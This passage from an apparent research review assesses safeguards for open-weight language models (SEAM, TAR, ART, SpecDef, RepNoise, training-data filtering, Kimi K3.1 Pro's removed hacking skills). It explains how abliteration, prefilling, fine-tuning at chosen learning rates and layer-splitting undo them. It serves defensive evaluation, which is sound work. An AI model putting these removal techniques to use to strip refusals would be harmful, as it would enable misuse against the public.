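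Prefilling was much less effective in these tests, though Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening and didn't try to improve it. Prefilling worked better on some smaller models, raising the success rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model protected by SEAM.

### How many tries count as one attack

Kuo and colleagues counted an abliteration request as successful if any of up to 96 differently edited models answered it, so their success rates depend on how many models were tried. With a single edited model picked at random, only 4% of BeaverTails requests succeeded against SEAM, compared with 2% without any attack. The success rate rose to 39% with 20 edited models and 73% with the full set.

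An attacker can do this, since editing a model takes little compute and nobody limits the number of tries. A skilled attacker would also choose better than at random. But an attacker who doesn't already know the answer would have to find it among dozens of wrong or incoherent ones, which the researchers had an automatic judge do. The comparison would have been fairer if the unattacked model had also been given 96 tries per request instead of one.

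TAR's results are harder to interpret. On HarmBench, the main results table gives abliteration a 33% success rate, but an appendix gives 77% for the full search on a TAR model of the same size. On BeaverTails, the main result is 26%, but a later experiment with a different automatic judge reports 83%. TAR either withstands abliteration fairly well or mostly fails, depending on which figures one uses.

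Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR, using 4 to 16 steps in each simulated attack instead of the 64 in TAR's main biology experiments. They tested only its protection of refusals, which was always TAR's weaker use, and did not test TAR's main claim, about dangerous knowledge. Abliteration targets refusals, so it should do little to a model that really lacks the knowledge.

### ART and the value of a partial defense

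Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) as a remedy. During training, the developer repeatedly abliterates a copy of the model, looks for the layer where abliteration most increases the likelihood of harmful answers, and changes the original weights to make such answers less likely after abliteration. This is essentially TAR's method of simulating an attack during training, applied to abliteration.

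On a small Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared protection against abliteration with protection against fine-tuning. The last column shows how an attacker would do by choosing the better method:

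| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusals | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone does nothing against fine-tuning, and an attacker facing TAR alone would obviously choose abliteration. Combining the two defenses lowers the attacker's best success rate to 67.0%, which is lower than with either defense alone. This is still weak protection, since two-thirds of harmful requests succeed, but it shows that a defense against only one kind of attack can help if another defense covers the rest. The results cover only two attacks, and someone could combine abliteration with fine-tuning or use a method that neither defense was designed to stop.

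Some developers now test their defenses against a wider range of attacks before publishing. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defense called PATCHER against four categories of adaptive attack, including attacks that change the training settings or the objective, and also against longer attacks. The paper claims only that adding steps on a dataset of fixed size becomes less effective, which leaves open what happens if the attacker collects more data.

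### Excluding the cheaper attack

Kuo and colleagues argue that tests of open-weight safeguards should include editing the weights, searching over edits and combining methods, because people who have the weights can do all of these. TAR's final threat model is narrower. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering attacks as ones that directly modify the weights, but then say they "focus solely on fine-tuning adversaries" and not on jailbreak prompts. Abliteration would therefore count as tampering by their definition, but it is outside the attacks they claim to resist. Prefilling resembles the prompts they exclude.

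Success with either method doesn't contradict TAR's narrower claim, because that claim is about fine-tuning and neither method uses it. The September 2024 version is easier to challenge, since it didn't yet contain the sentence limiting the work to fine-tuning. But the abliteration results come from a model retrained with shorter simulated attacks, so they are weak evidence against any version of the original.

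SEAM's developers worded their claim more broadly, describing a "no-win situation" for adversaries. This implies that attackers have no good option, but abliteration is one. If the abliteration result holds for the developers' own models, it refutes this description but not their experiments, in which the attackers always fine-tuned the model on harmful data.

Kuo and colleagues also overreach when they write that these safeguards rest on the assumption that attackers must introduce harmful capabilities through fine-tuning. But SEAM's developers describe fine-tuning as a way to compromise a model's guardrails, and TAR's developers discuss removing refusals. One can also defend against fine-tuning without believing it's the only way to get harmful answers.

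So a developer may exclude a cheaper attack without making a false claim. UL does something similar when it rates a safe's steel and its lock separately, and researchers would make little progress if every defense had to stop everything at once. It is also useful to know which part of a system failed. The harder question is what a defense with such an exclusion is worth on its own. If an attacker can choose freely among methods, the cost of misuse is

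cost of misuse = min(cost of fine-tuning, cost of abliteration, cost of any other method)

Suppose abliteration takes one hour and fine-tuning takes two. If a defense makes fine-tuning take 200 hours, the fastest attack still takes one hour. If abliteration took 150 hours instead, the same defense would increase the time needed for the fastest attack from two hours to 150, even though the developer excluded abliteration from the defense's scope in both cases.

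A defense therefore loses little of its value by excluding a more expensive attack, but it can lose nearly all of it by excluding a cheaper one that works. The formula doesn't account for the fact that one method may give worse answers than another, or that some attackers may not know every method. But abliteration was public before TAR's final version appeared, and an attacker only needs to find a copy that someone else has edited. If a safeguard protects refusals, a developer who excludes abliteration should at least report how the model does against it, or name the other defense that is supposed to stop it.

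## SpecDef, a defense published with its own limit

In February 2026, a team led by Domenic Rosati, who had also led the work on RepNoise, published a defense together with a proof that an informed attacker can undo it. The defense, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), makes further training of a released model so slow or unstable that it fails, but it offers no protection against determined attackers (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*). The team also re-tested earlier defenses, including TAR and RepNoise, at five learning rates. The number of training steps a defense withstood varied so much with the learning rate that a limit stated only in steps means very little.

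### Why curvature costs steps

Fine-tuning reduces the model's error, or loss, on the attacker's data. The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes with position, and it is high across a narrow ravine. A large step there lands higher up on the opposite wall, so the attacker needs a low learning rate, which keeps the steps small. Small steps make progress slow along the ravine's gently sloping floor.

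Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result for gradient descent, the simplest form of training:

k = (L · d / ε)²

Here k is the number of steps, L is the greatest curvature, d is the distance between the released weights and the weights where training would settle, and ε is how small the gradient has to become. The formula assumes a learning rate of 1/L. Doubling the curvature quadruples k. With Nesterov's method, the best possible method of this type for bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the square root of L.

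Taking k steps is always enough, but the formula doesn't prove that fewer would fail. A larger k therefore gives reason to expect slow training but doesn't guarantee it.

A loss with only two weights, a and b, shows where the slowdown comes from:

loss = ½ (L · a² + b²)

The curvature is L in the direction of a and 1 in the direction of b, and both weights should end at zero. Each step multiplies a by (1 − ηL) and b by (1 − η), where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2/L, a grows with every step and training fails. At a rate of 1/L, a reaches zero immediately, but b shrinks only by a fraction 1/L per step:

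| Curvature L | Learning rate 1/L | Steps until b falls to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,603 |

Increasing the curvature tenfold increases the number of steps about tenfold. The general formula gives a hundredfold increase because it also covers losses with less convenient shapes.

Rosati and colleagues call this approach convergence-rate control, since the defender controls how quickly training converges. They considered increasing d instead of L, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal. They also considered leading the attacker into a dead end, a position with a high loss and no downhill direction. Such positions are rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding randomness. They therefore chose to increase curvature. If curvature forces the learning rate low enough, the updates become too small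 to change the computer's stored numbers.

### How SpecDef reshapes the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. Replacing it with two layers, one that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001, would give the same output. But if training then raised the second multiplier by 0.0001, the output would double. The same change to the original layer would only raise its multiplier from 2 to 2.0001.

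SpecDef does this to a model's weight matrices, the tables of weights in its layers. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, called its singular values. In the main language-model tests, the developers multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a number α (alpha), then inserted extra layers to cancel the effect. They prove that larger singular values raise a lower bound on the curvature. This bound can be weak if the neighboring layers barely respond to the stretched directions, so developers still have to find a suitable α by testing.

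SpecDef requires no training. Applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, takes less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs 48,000 simulated attack steps. SpecDef also does little damage, as scores on four general tests changed by at most one percentage point even with an α of one billion.

But the model can no longer learn harmless things either. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues openly presented the method as a lock on all training. They compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and e-books, and discussed laws against circumventing such locks. Even a weak lock could have some value under these laws, because it would be hard to claim that removing it was an accident.

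### Runs that ended in collapse

In the language-model tests, an attack succeeded if the model scored above 60% on WMDP biology questions or gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time. The developers stopped a run early if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They counted this as a success for the defense, because attackers want a working model.

The biology test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already treated with an unlearning method called ELM. Without SpecDef, its score passed 60% after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With an α of 10,000, every run collapsed after about ten steps, with a score near 20%. Training on harmful answers was harder to stop. Some runs did not collapse at an α of 10,000, and all of them collapsed only at one million. GPT-OSS-20B passed the threshold for harmful answers after 193 to 580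 steps without SpecDef, but with an α of 10,000 all its runs collapsed by step 10.

The team also tested a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that had been trained not to produce nudity. After fine-tuning, the unprotected model produced nudity in 119 of 205 images on average. An earlier defense, IMMA, reduced this to 62, and SpecDef reduced it to zero. But a model can also avoid nudity by producing no recognizable images. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, the attacked model produced only black images when SpecDef was applied strongly enough.

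A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. With an α of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, training runs on harmful answers averaged 33 steps, compared with 293 without the defense. Some of these runs collapsed, but any that didn't must have reached the target several times faster. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate stretching enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as training stays stable.

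A very low learning rate can also keep training stable. In the Van Gogh test, rates far below the usual one brought the style back when α was 10,000, but not when it was one million. The language-model tests used no rate below the lowest at which an undefended model learned, so they left out the rates at which a model with SpecDef would be most likely to train successfully. The theory suggests that a large enough α would block those rates too, but the biology results don't establish that 10,000 is large enough.

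### The cost of undoing it

The limit theorem concerns an attacker who knows that the developer has raised the curvature. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. By adding at most

(k − 1) · n

layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to M^(1/k) without changing the model's outputs. (Here k is the number of layers that replace each original one, no longer the number of steps.) The attacker spreads one enormous stretch over several moderate ones, just as 100 × 100 × 100 makes one million. If M is one million, the trade-off looks like this:

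| Layers in place of each original | Largest singular value | Approximate model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1× |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2× |
| 3 | 100 | 3× |
| 6 | 10 | 6× |

The attacker's overhead grows in proportion to the size of the model, but only logarithmically with the defender's multiplier, M. If the defender raised M a thousandfold, from one million to one billion, an attacker aiming for a largest value of 10 would need nine layers instead of six, which would make the attacker's model only 50% larger.

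A companion theorem extends this result beyond SpecDef. It assumes the inputs have a maximum size and that the simple operations between weight matrices don't amplify them much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so any defense that relies on raising it this way is open to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues consider the assumptions mild, since words and pixels have bounded values in practice and a counterexample would need a very unusual architecture.

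The theorems are about curvature, so the team also had to test whether training would work again. In a Llama model with one altered layer, one added layer overcame an α of 100,000, two overcame one million and three overcame one billion. The model then scored above 60% on the biology questions after 130, 100 and 30 training steps, respectively.

They also altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful training. Undoing SpecDef increased the model's parameter count about fourfold at an α of 100,000 and tenfold at ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so 100 steps would take twelve and a half minutes. Making an 8-billion-parameter model ten times larger would be a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but not for an organization with a data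 center.

Even the hobbyist might not need this extra computation. The developers acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's added layers back into the ones they compensate for, which would return the model to its original size. They didn't try to hide the layers, because the general attack would defeat a hidden version as well. The theorem therefore gives the maximum extra computation an attacker needs, and for SpecDef the actual amount is close to zero. SpecDef is a barrier only to attackers who don't know how it works, although the developers write that such methods can be a meaningful barrier for attackers with little computing power.

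Other researchers have accepted the admission. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues propose another way to lock models against all fine-tuning. They write that Rosati's team acknowledges that adaptive attackers can trivially revert its defense.

### Which defenses the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues claim too much in the main text when they apply their result to "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives". They report in the appendix that the weights of models defended with TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods have singular values much like those of the original model. These defenses don't work by raising curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in the same appendix that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods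 as a class".

The team suspects that the earlier defenses do nearly the opposite, making the loss unusually flat in the directions the attacker needs. The gradient is then so small that a low learning rate achieves almost nothing. To test this, they used a mild version of SpecDef as an attack, steepening the loss without making training unstable. The RepNoise model had stayed below 60% on the biology questions for all 510 steps of a run, but now it passed 60% after about 26 steps. TAR's runs ended after about 70 steps on average, though at least one collapsed. This is strong evidence against the models tested, but it doesn't prove that every defense of this kind must fail.

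*Safety Anchor* (2026) makes a separate theoretical argument that if a defense blocks particular directions of harmful training, an attacker can find others that still lead to harmful behavior, because a large model has so many. Neither argument applies to a model that never learned the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues also leave open whether special hardware or encryption could provide real security for open weights.

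### Safety without an adversary

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, and the developer wants to prevent accidental misuse or make refusals harder to remove by mistake. In the security regime, the safeguard faces motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets. They recommend convergence-rate control only for the safety regime. They write that even a defense that took a lot of computing power to defeat would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wanted to develop weapons.

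SpecDef's threat model excludes anyone able to train a comparable model from scratch, the same limit that Tamirisa and colleagues suggested for TAR. It also excludes distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the released one. That exclusion is harder to justify, since imitating a model can be much cheaper than developing one. Because SpecDef leaves the model's answers unchanged, it does nothing to stop someone from getting harmful answers without training, for example by prefilling.

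The developers avoided most of the dispute that followed RepNoise by stating SpecDef's limit in the abstract. Their claim covers only the safety regime, not the security regime, so an attack that adds layers is outside its budget and can't refute it. Undoing SpecDef this way would only confirm what they had proved.

SpecDef is less clearly useful in the safety regime. People who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes are the most likely to weaken its refusals by accident, and SpecDef protects the refusals by preventing these people from fine-tuning at all. RepNoise's developers warned in 2024 that a defense of this kind would give harmless users a reason to remove it. SpecDef suits a developer who wants people to run a model but not adapt it, though letting people adapt a model is much of the reason for releasing its weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only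 certain kinds of training.

### Steps to recovery at five learning rates

To compare earlier defenses, the team fine-tuned defended models that other groups had released, all based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They trained on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested on 255 others. Each run used six questions per step and went through the training questions up to three times, for a maximum of 510 steps. The table shows how many steps each model took to pass 60%, averaged over three random seeds. If a model hadn't passed 60% by step 510, its final score is in brackets.

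| Defense | Starting score | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

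ELM, RMU, NPO and GradDiff are unlearning methods, and not all of them were designed to resist tampering. At the lowest rate, TAR appears to withstand the whole attack, but at ten times that rate it lasts about 66 steps. It still does better than most of the others, lasting roughly three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model at the higher rates. Only a model trained from scratch on filtered data does better at the two highest rates.

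The 60% threshold makes some of these results look better than they are. The undefended model scored only 48% before training, so passing 60% requires more than regaining what a defense removed. At the lowest rate, RMU finished at 56% and NPO at 51%, both above the undefended model's starting score. Because the attack used questions in the same format as the test, some of the improvement probably came from getting better at the test. TAR's 31% is the only result in that column that looks like strong resistance.

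GradDiff's average of 223 steps is also misleading, because an attacker would need only one fast run. The standard deviation was 248 steps, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that lasted all 510.

The table also bears on TAR's final claim that it resists hundreds of steps, which the longer attacks by Qi and colleagues had left unsettled. TAR failed after 66 steps and about 400 questions, whereas even the smallest of its own 500-step tests used 16,000 text sequences. If the public copy represents TAR fairly, this attack breaks the reduced claim within its stated limits. TAR's developers could object that they had tested mainly with biology texts, not test questions, but their threat model doesn't restrict attackers to such texts.

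RepNoise shows a similar pattern with harmful answers. After 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, its developers' own model gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. At five times that learning rate, the share of harmful answers passed 60% after about 216 steps.

### What a number of steps leaves out

If the learning rate only determined the speed of training, ten times the rate would mean a tenth of the steps. TAR comes close to this at the three middle rates, where the rate multiplied by the number of steps is nearly constant:

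- 5 × 126 = 630
- 8 × 76 = 608
- 10 × 66 = 660

By this rule, TAR would have failed at the lowest rate after 600 to 660 steps. The testers stopped at 510, so TAR may have survived mainly because the test was short.

RepNoise doesn't follow the rule. It took about 40 steps to pass 60% at five times the lowest learning rate, so the rule would predict about 200 steps at the lowest rate, but it still hadn't passed 60% there after 510. Besides speed, the learning rate influences which kind of solution training finds, according to a summary of work by Maria Matveev and colleagues from MCML (2026), a machine-learning research center in Munich. A defense that survives an attack at one learning rate may therefore fail against an attack with the same number of steps at another rate.

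The RepNoise team's definition of weak resistance counted only steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers a more complete definition. It measures resistance as

τ(θ; P) = the first step at which the attacker's expected loss is at most ε

where θ is the released model and P is the attack protocol. The protocol specifies which weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the rule for the learning rate and any random sampling. Without P, the number of steps has no definite value, so a promise of 500 steps should hold under the attacker's best protocol as a whole, not only at the best learning rate.

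A limit stated in training steps wouldn't be enough for SpecDef, because the attacker can add layers to the network before training it. The altered Llama model recovered in 30 to 130 steps, roughly as quickly as one without SpecDef, but each step took more computation because the model was larger. A limit in steps doesn't include this extra computation. A limit on total computation would, provided that developers measured it with the attacker's best choice of network and settings.

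## Removing dangerous material from the training data

RepNoise and TAR both start from a model that has already learned dangerous material and are meant to stop attackers from recovering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep a model from learning the material. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained new models from scratch, and reported that these models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is 20 times the number of steps given as an example in TAR's final threat model. The two budgets also measure different things, because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material rather than recover it.

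### How the filter works

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of general text, a stage called pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

To decide what to remove, they started from the WMDP team's collection of 24,453 papers, which includes the sources of WMDP's biology questions. A language model read about 15,000 of them and listed their specialized terms, and a second check cut the list to 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the web pages, went straight into the training data.

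The developers tried two ways of handling the rest. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document. Their weak filter did the same for the 500 billion tokens of web pages, but for the final 50 billion tokens the developers ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and put back those it labeled harmless.

Matching keywords is imprecise. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on threat-related biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The developers preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it has to be done before training, so a developer who later discovers a gap in the filter may have to train the model again. All the pretraining runs for the project together cost $476,000.

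Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The developers trained the filtered models on some documents more than once to make up for the deleted ones, and used an unfiltered model with the same design as the control. To compare filtering with safeguards added after training, they applied Circuit Breaking to copies of the unfiltered model. This method trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. They left out TAR because it requires a lot of computation and had done poorly in re-tests.

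### What the filtered models still knew

Three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions from the answer choices alone, without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored the remaining 868 questions separately. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the tester checks how likely the model finds each answer on its own. These are the scores before any attack:

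| Model | All questions | Answerable from choices alone | Remaining 868 | Choices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than guessing when the answer choices are hidden. On the 868 questions, it still scores almost ten points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so by that measure the filter removed only about half of the advantage. The rest could come from general biology knowledge, subtler test-taking tricks, or documents the filter missed.

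The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the developers trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them remained.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% over four tests, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. But all of these models were weak by the standards of their time. The developers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72%.

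### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the WMDP papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. They did two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at the same learning rate. The papers were well suited to the attack because they included some that the test questions were drawn from.

They report that the filtered models resisted attacks better than the models with Circuit Breaking in every comparison but one, and that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. However, they show the scores after the attacks only as curves in a graph, and they never define "substantial resistance" as a number. In the earlier formula's terms, they state the budget B but not the threshold τ, so a critic can tell whether an attack was within the budget but not what score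 would disprove the claim.

The exception was an attack that altered the models' activations. The developers tuned it on 32 questions, and it worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the choices were hidden. Since 32 questions can't teach a model much virology, the developers suspect the attack mainly taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The paper's most convincing evidence comes from fine-tuning on harmless text. Repeating the main attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers quickly defeated Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This test closely resembles the check for hidden knowledge that Qi and colleagues proposed, which RepNoise and TAR both failed.

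### Unlocking and teaching

If a model has only suppressed its knowledge, an attacker can unlock it with text that contains none of the missing facts. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker's text has to supply it:

cost of unlocking ≈ computation

cost of teaching ≈ computation + finding and preparing the material

The 17-hour main attack used two processors, so at an assumed $3 per processor-hour the computation would cost about $100. The training data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get help from experts. At $20,000, the data would cost about 200 times as much as the computation.

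The 10,000 steps are the less informative half of the budget. The developers say that this isn't very much fine-tuning, because someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The 300 million tokens are closer to what an attacker might run short of, but they measure the amount of text, not what a model can learn from it. A model might learn more from a small collection chosen by an expert than from a large one of loosely related papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to its effect.

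The work of collecting the material also falls mainly on the first attacker, who can then share the collection or the retrained model. The filter, the attack and the test in *Deep Ignorance* all draw on the same WMDP papers. A filter built from those papers may work less well against threats the papers don't cover.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. It therefore isn't surprising in itself if an attack eventually teaches a filtered model the biology removed from its training data, but it counts against the defense if the attack takes less fine-tuning or data than the developers claimed.

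### When the attacker supplies the text

An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question, but models with Circuit Breaking did not. Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking protected against this attack, but no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

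Getting a model to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt isn't a break. The developers claim that the models lack the knowledge and are hard to teach by fine-tuning, and the paper's abstract states that they can still use such information when it is in the prompt. Excluding prompts makes more sense here than it did for TAR, since the prompt itself contains the knowledge.

The defense is less valuable because its stated limits exclude an attack that can be easier than the fine-tuning they cover. Someone who has collected papers for fine-tuning can instead put the relevant ones in the model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the information could use it without a model. This is true of looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing if a capable model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who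 couldn't follow them alone.

The developers designed the experiment's questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a good score shows that a model can read the abstract but doesn't settle how much help it would give. The models had also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, a few pages. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the announcement of a 2026 open-weight model, gives a context limit of one million tokens, enough for roughly 160 papers of the average length in the WMDP collection. The exclusion probably matters more for models like that than for the ones in the study.

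### A faster attack with test questions

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their February 2026 comparison of defenses at different learning rates. They tested it only at their two highest rates, because even the unfiltered version learned too little at the lower ones. At the lower of the two, the model's score rose from 40.8% to 47.6% within 510 steps, well below their 60% threshold. At the other rate, three times as high, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between these two.

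The attack used 126 steps of six questions each, or about 750 questions, which amount to a tiny fraction of 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues didn't restrict the learning rate, and practice questions on biological threats are arguably "biothreat-related text". The attack was therefore within the stated limits, though it is harder to say whether it broke the defense.

The 60% threshold is higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored before any attack, so the attack did more than restore what the filter had removed. It also trained the model on questions from the same test, which could have taught it facts, tricks or both. A rough calculation helps to separate them. Suppose the attacked model learned to answer every question that is solvable from the choices alone, and learned nothing else. Its score would be

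0.318 × 100% + 0.682 × 34.7% ≈ 55.5%

The actual final score was 61.8%. To reach that, the model would also have had to improve from 34.7% to about 44% on the other questions, slightly above the unfiltered model's 43.2%. So these shortcuts alone can't explain the result, assuming the 255 test questions had the same mix as the whole set.

In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues took models whose training data had been filtered and trained them on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them harder to teach. The false texts often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the texts had made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

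The comparison also lacks a control, because Rosati and colleagues report no results for the unfiltered version of the same model. Their undefended Llama model is a poor substitute since it had trained on far more data. A fairer test would attack the filtered and unfiltered models with the same questions and score both with the answer choices hidden.

Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume an attacker needs 10,000 steps. It also qualifies the claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as other safeguards. A Llama model defended with a form of Circuit Breaking lasted about 23 steps at both rates. The filtered model lasted at least 22 times as long at the lower rate, but only about five times as long at the higher one. At the higher rate, it lasted about twice as long as a model defended with TAR.

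This test covers only a small part of the original number of steps, so it doesn't show how the filtered models would perform under attacks larger than the stated budget, such as one using a billion tokens of well-chosen text.

### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer questions about virology, but not to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering can't easily keep a model from learning to respond in harmful ways.

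Filtering has had mixed results for knowledge too. According to Casper and colleagues, it has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrower scientific topics, and it was ineffective in tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

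In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported an attempt to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had trained it specifically to hack (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

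The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In an internal test, each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The removal therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

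An attacker might make up that difference by trying again. If each model's chance of success were the same for every task and independent across attempts, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% in three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 43% per attempt. The released model would then solve 89% of the tasks in four attempts and 94% in five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model might never solve some of them, however often it tried.

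According to Maier's account of the announcement, Moonshot states no attacker budget and describes no fine-tuning tests. The company aimed to keep its public weights from extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that have been available for at least three months. Without a stated budget, a recovery from 81% to 90.5% wouldn't be an in-budget break. It could still undermine the company's reasoning, because those proprietary models should be compared with the best version of K3.1 Pro that somebody could make from the weights.

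TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were public. By early December, nobody appeared to have published a measurement of how much of the missing ability fine-tuning restores. The closest government test is of the older Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. If K3.1 Pro's safeguards are no better, an attacker can use most of its hacking ability without altering the model.

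Some of the rest may be easy to unlock, because Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further training. The removal therefore came after pretraining, when the model may already have learned a good deal about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data at every stage of training. Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on ordinary, harmless text could help show whether the ability is still there. If its hacking score rose, the removal had left the ability in place.

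The main obstacle to such a test may be the model's size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than two processors can hold. The size also keeps out attackers with little hardware, at least until someone shares a modified copy. Moonshot's hacking test is internal, so outside researchers would need a comparable test of their own to run on the released model before and after fine-tuning.

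## Benchmarks that search over attacks

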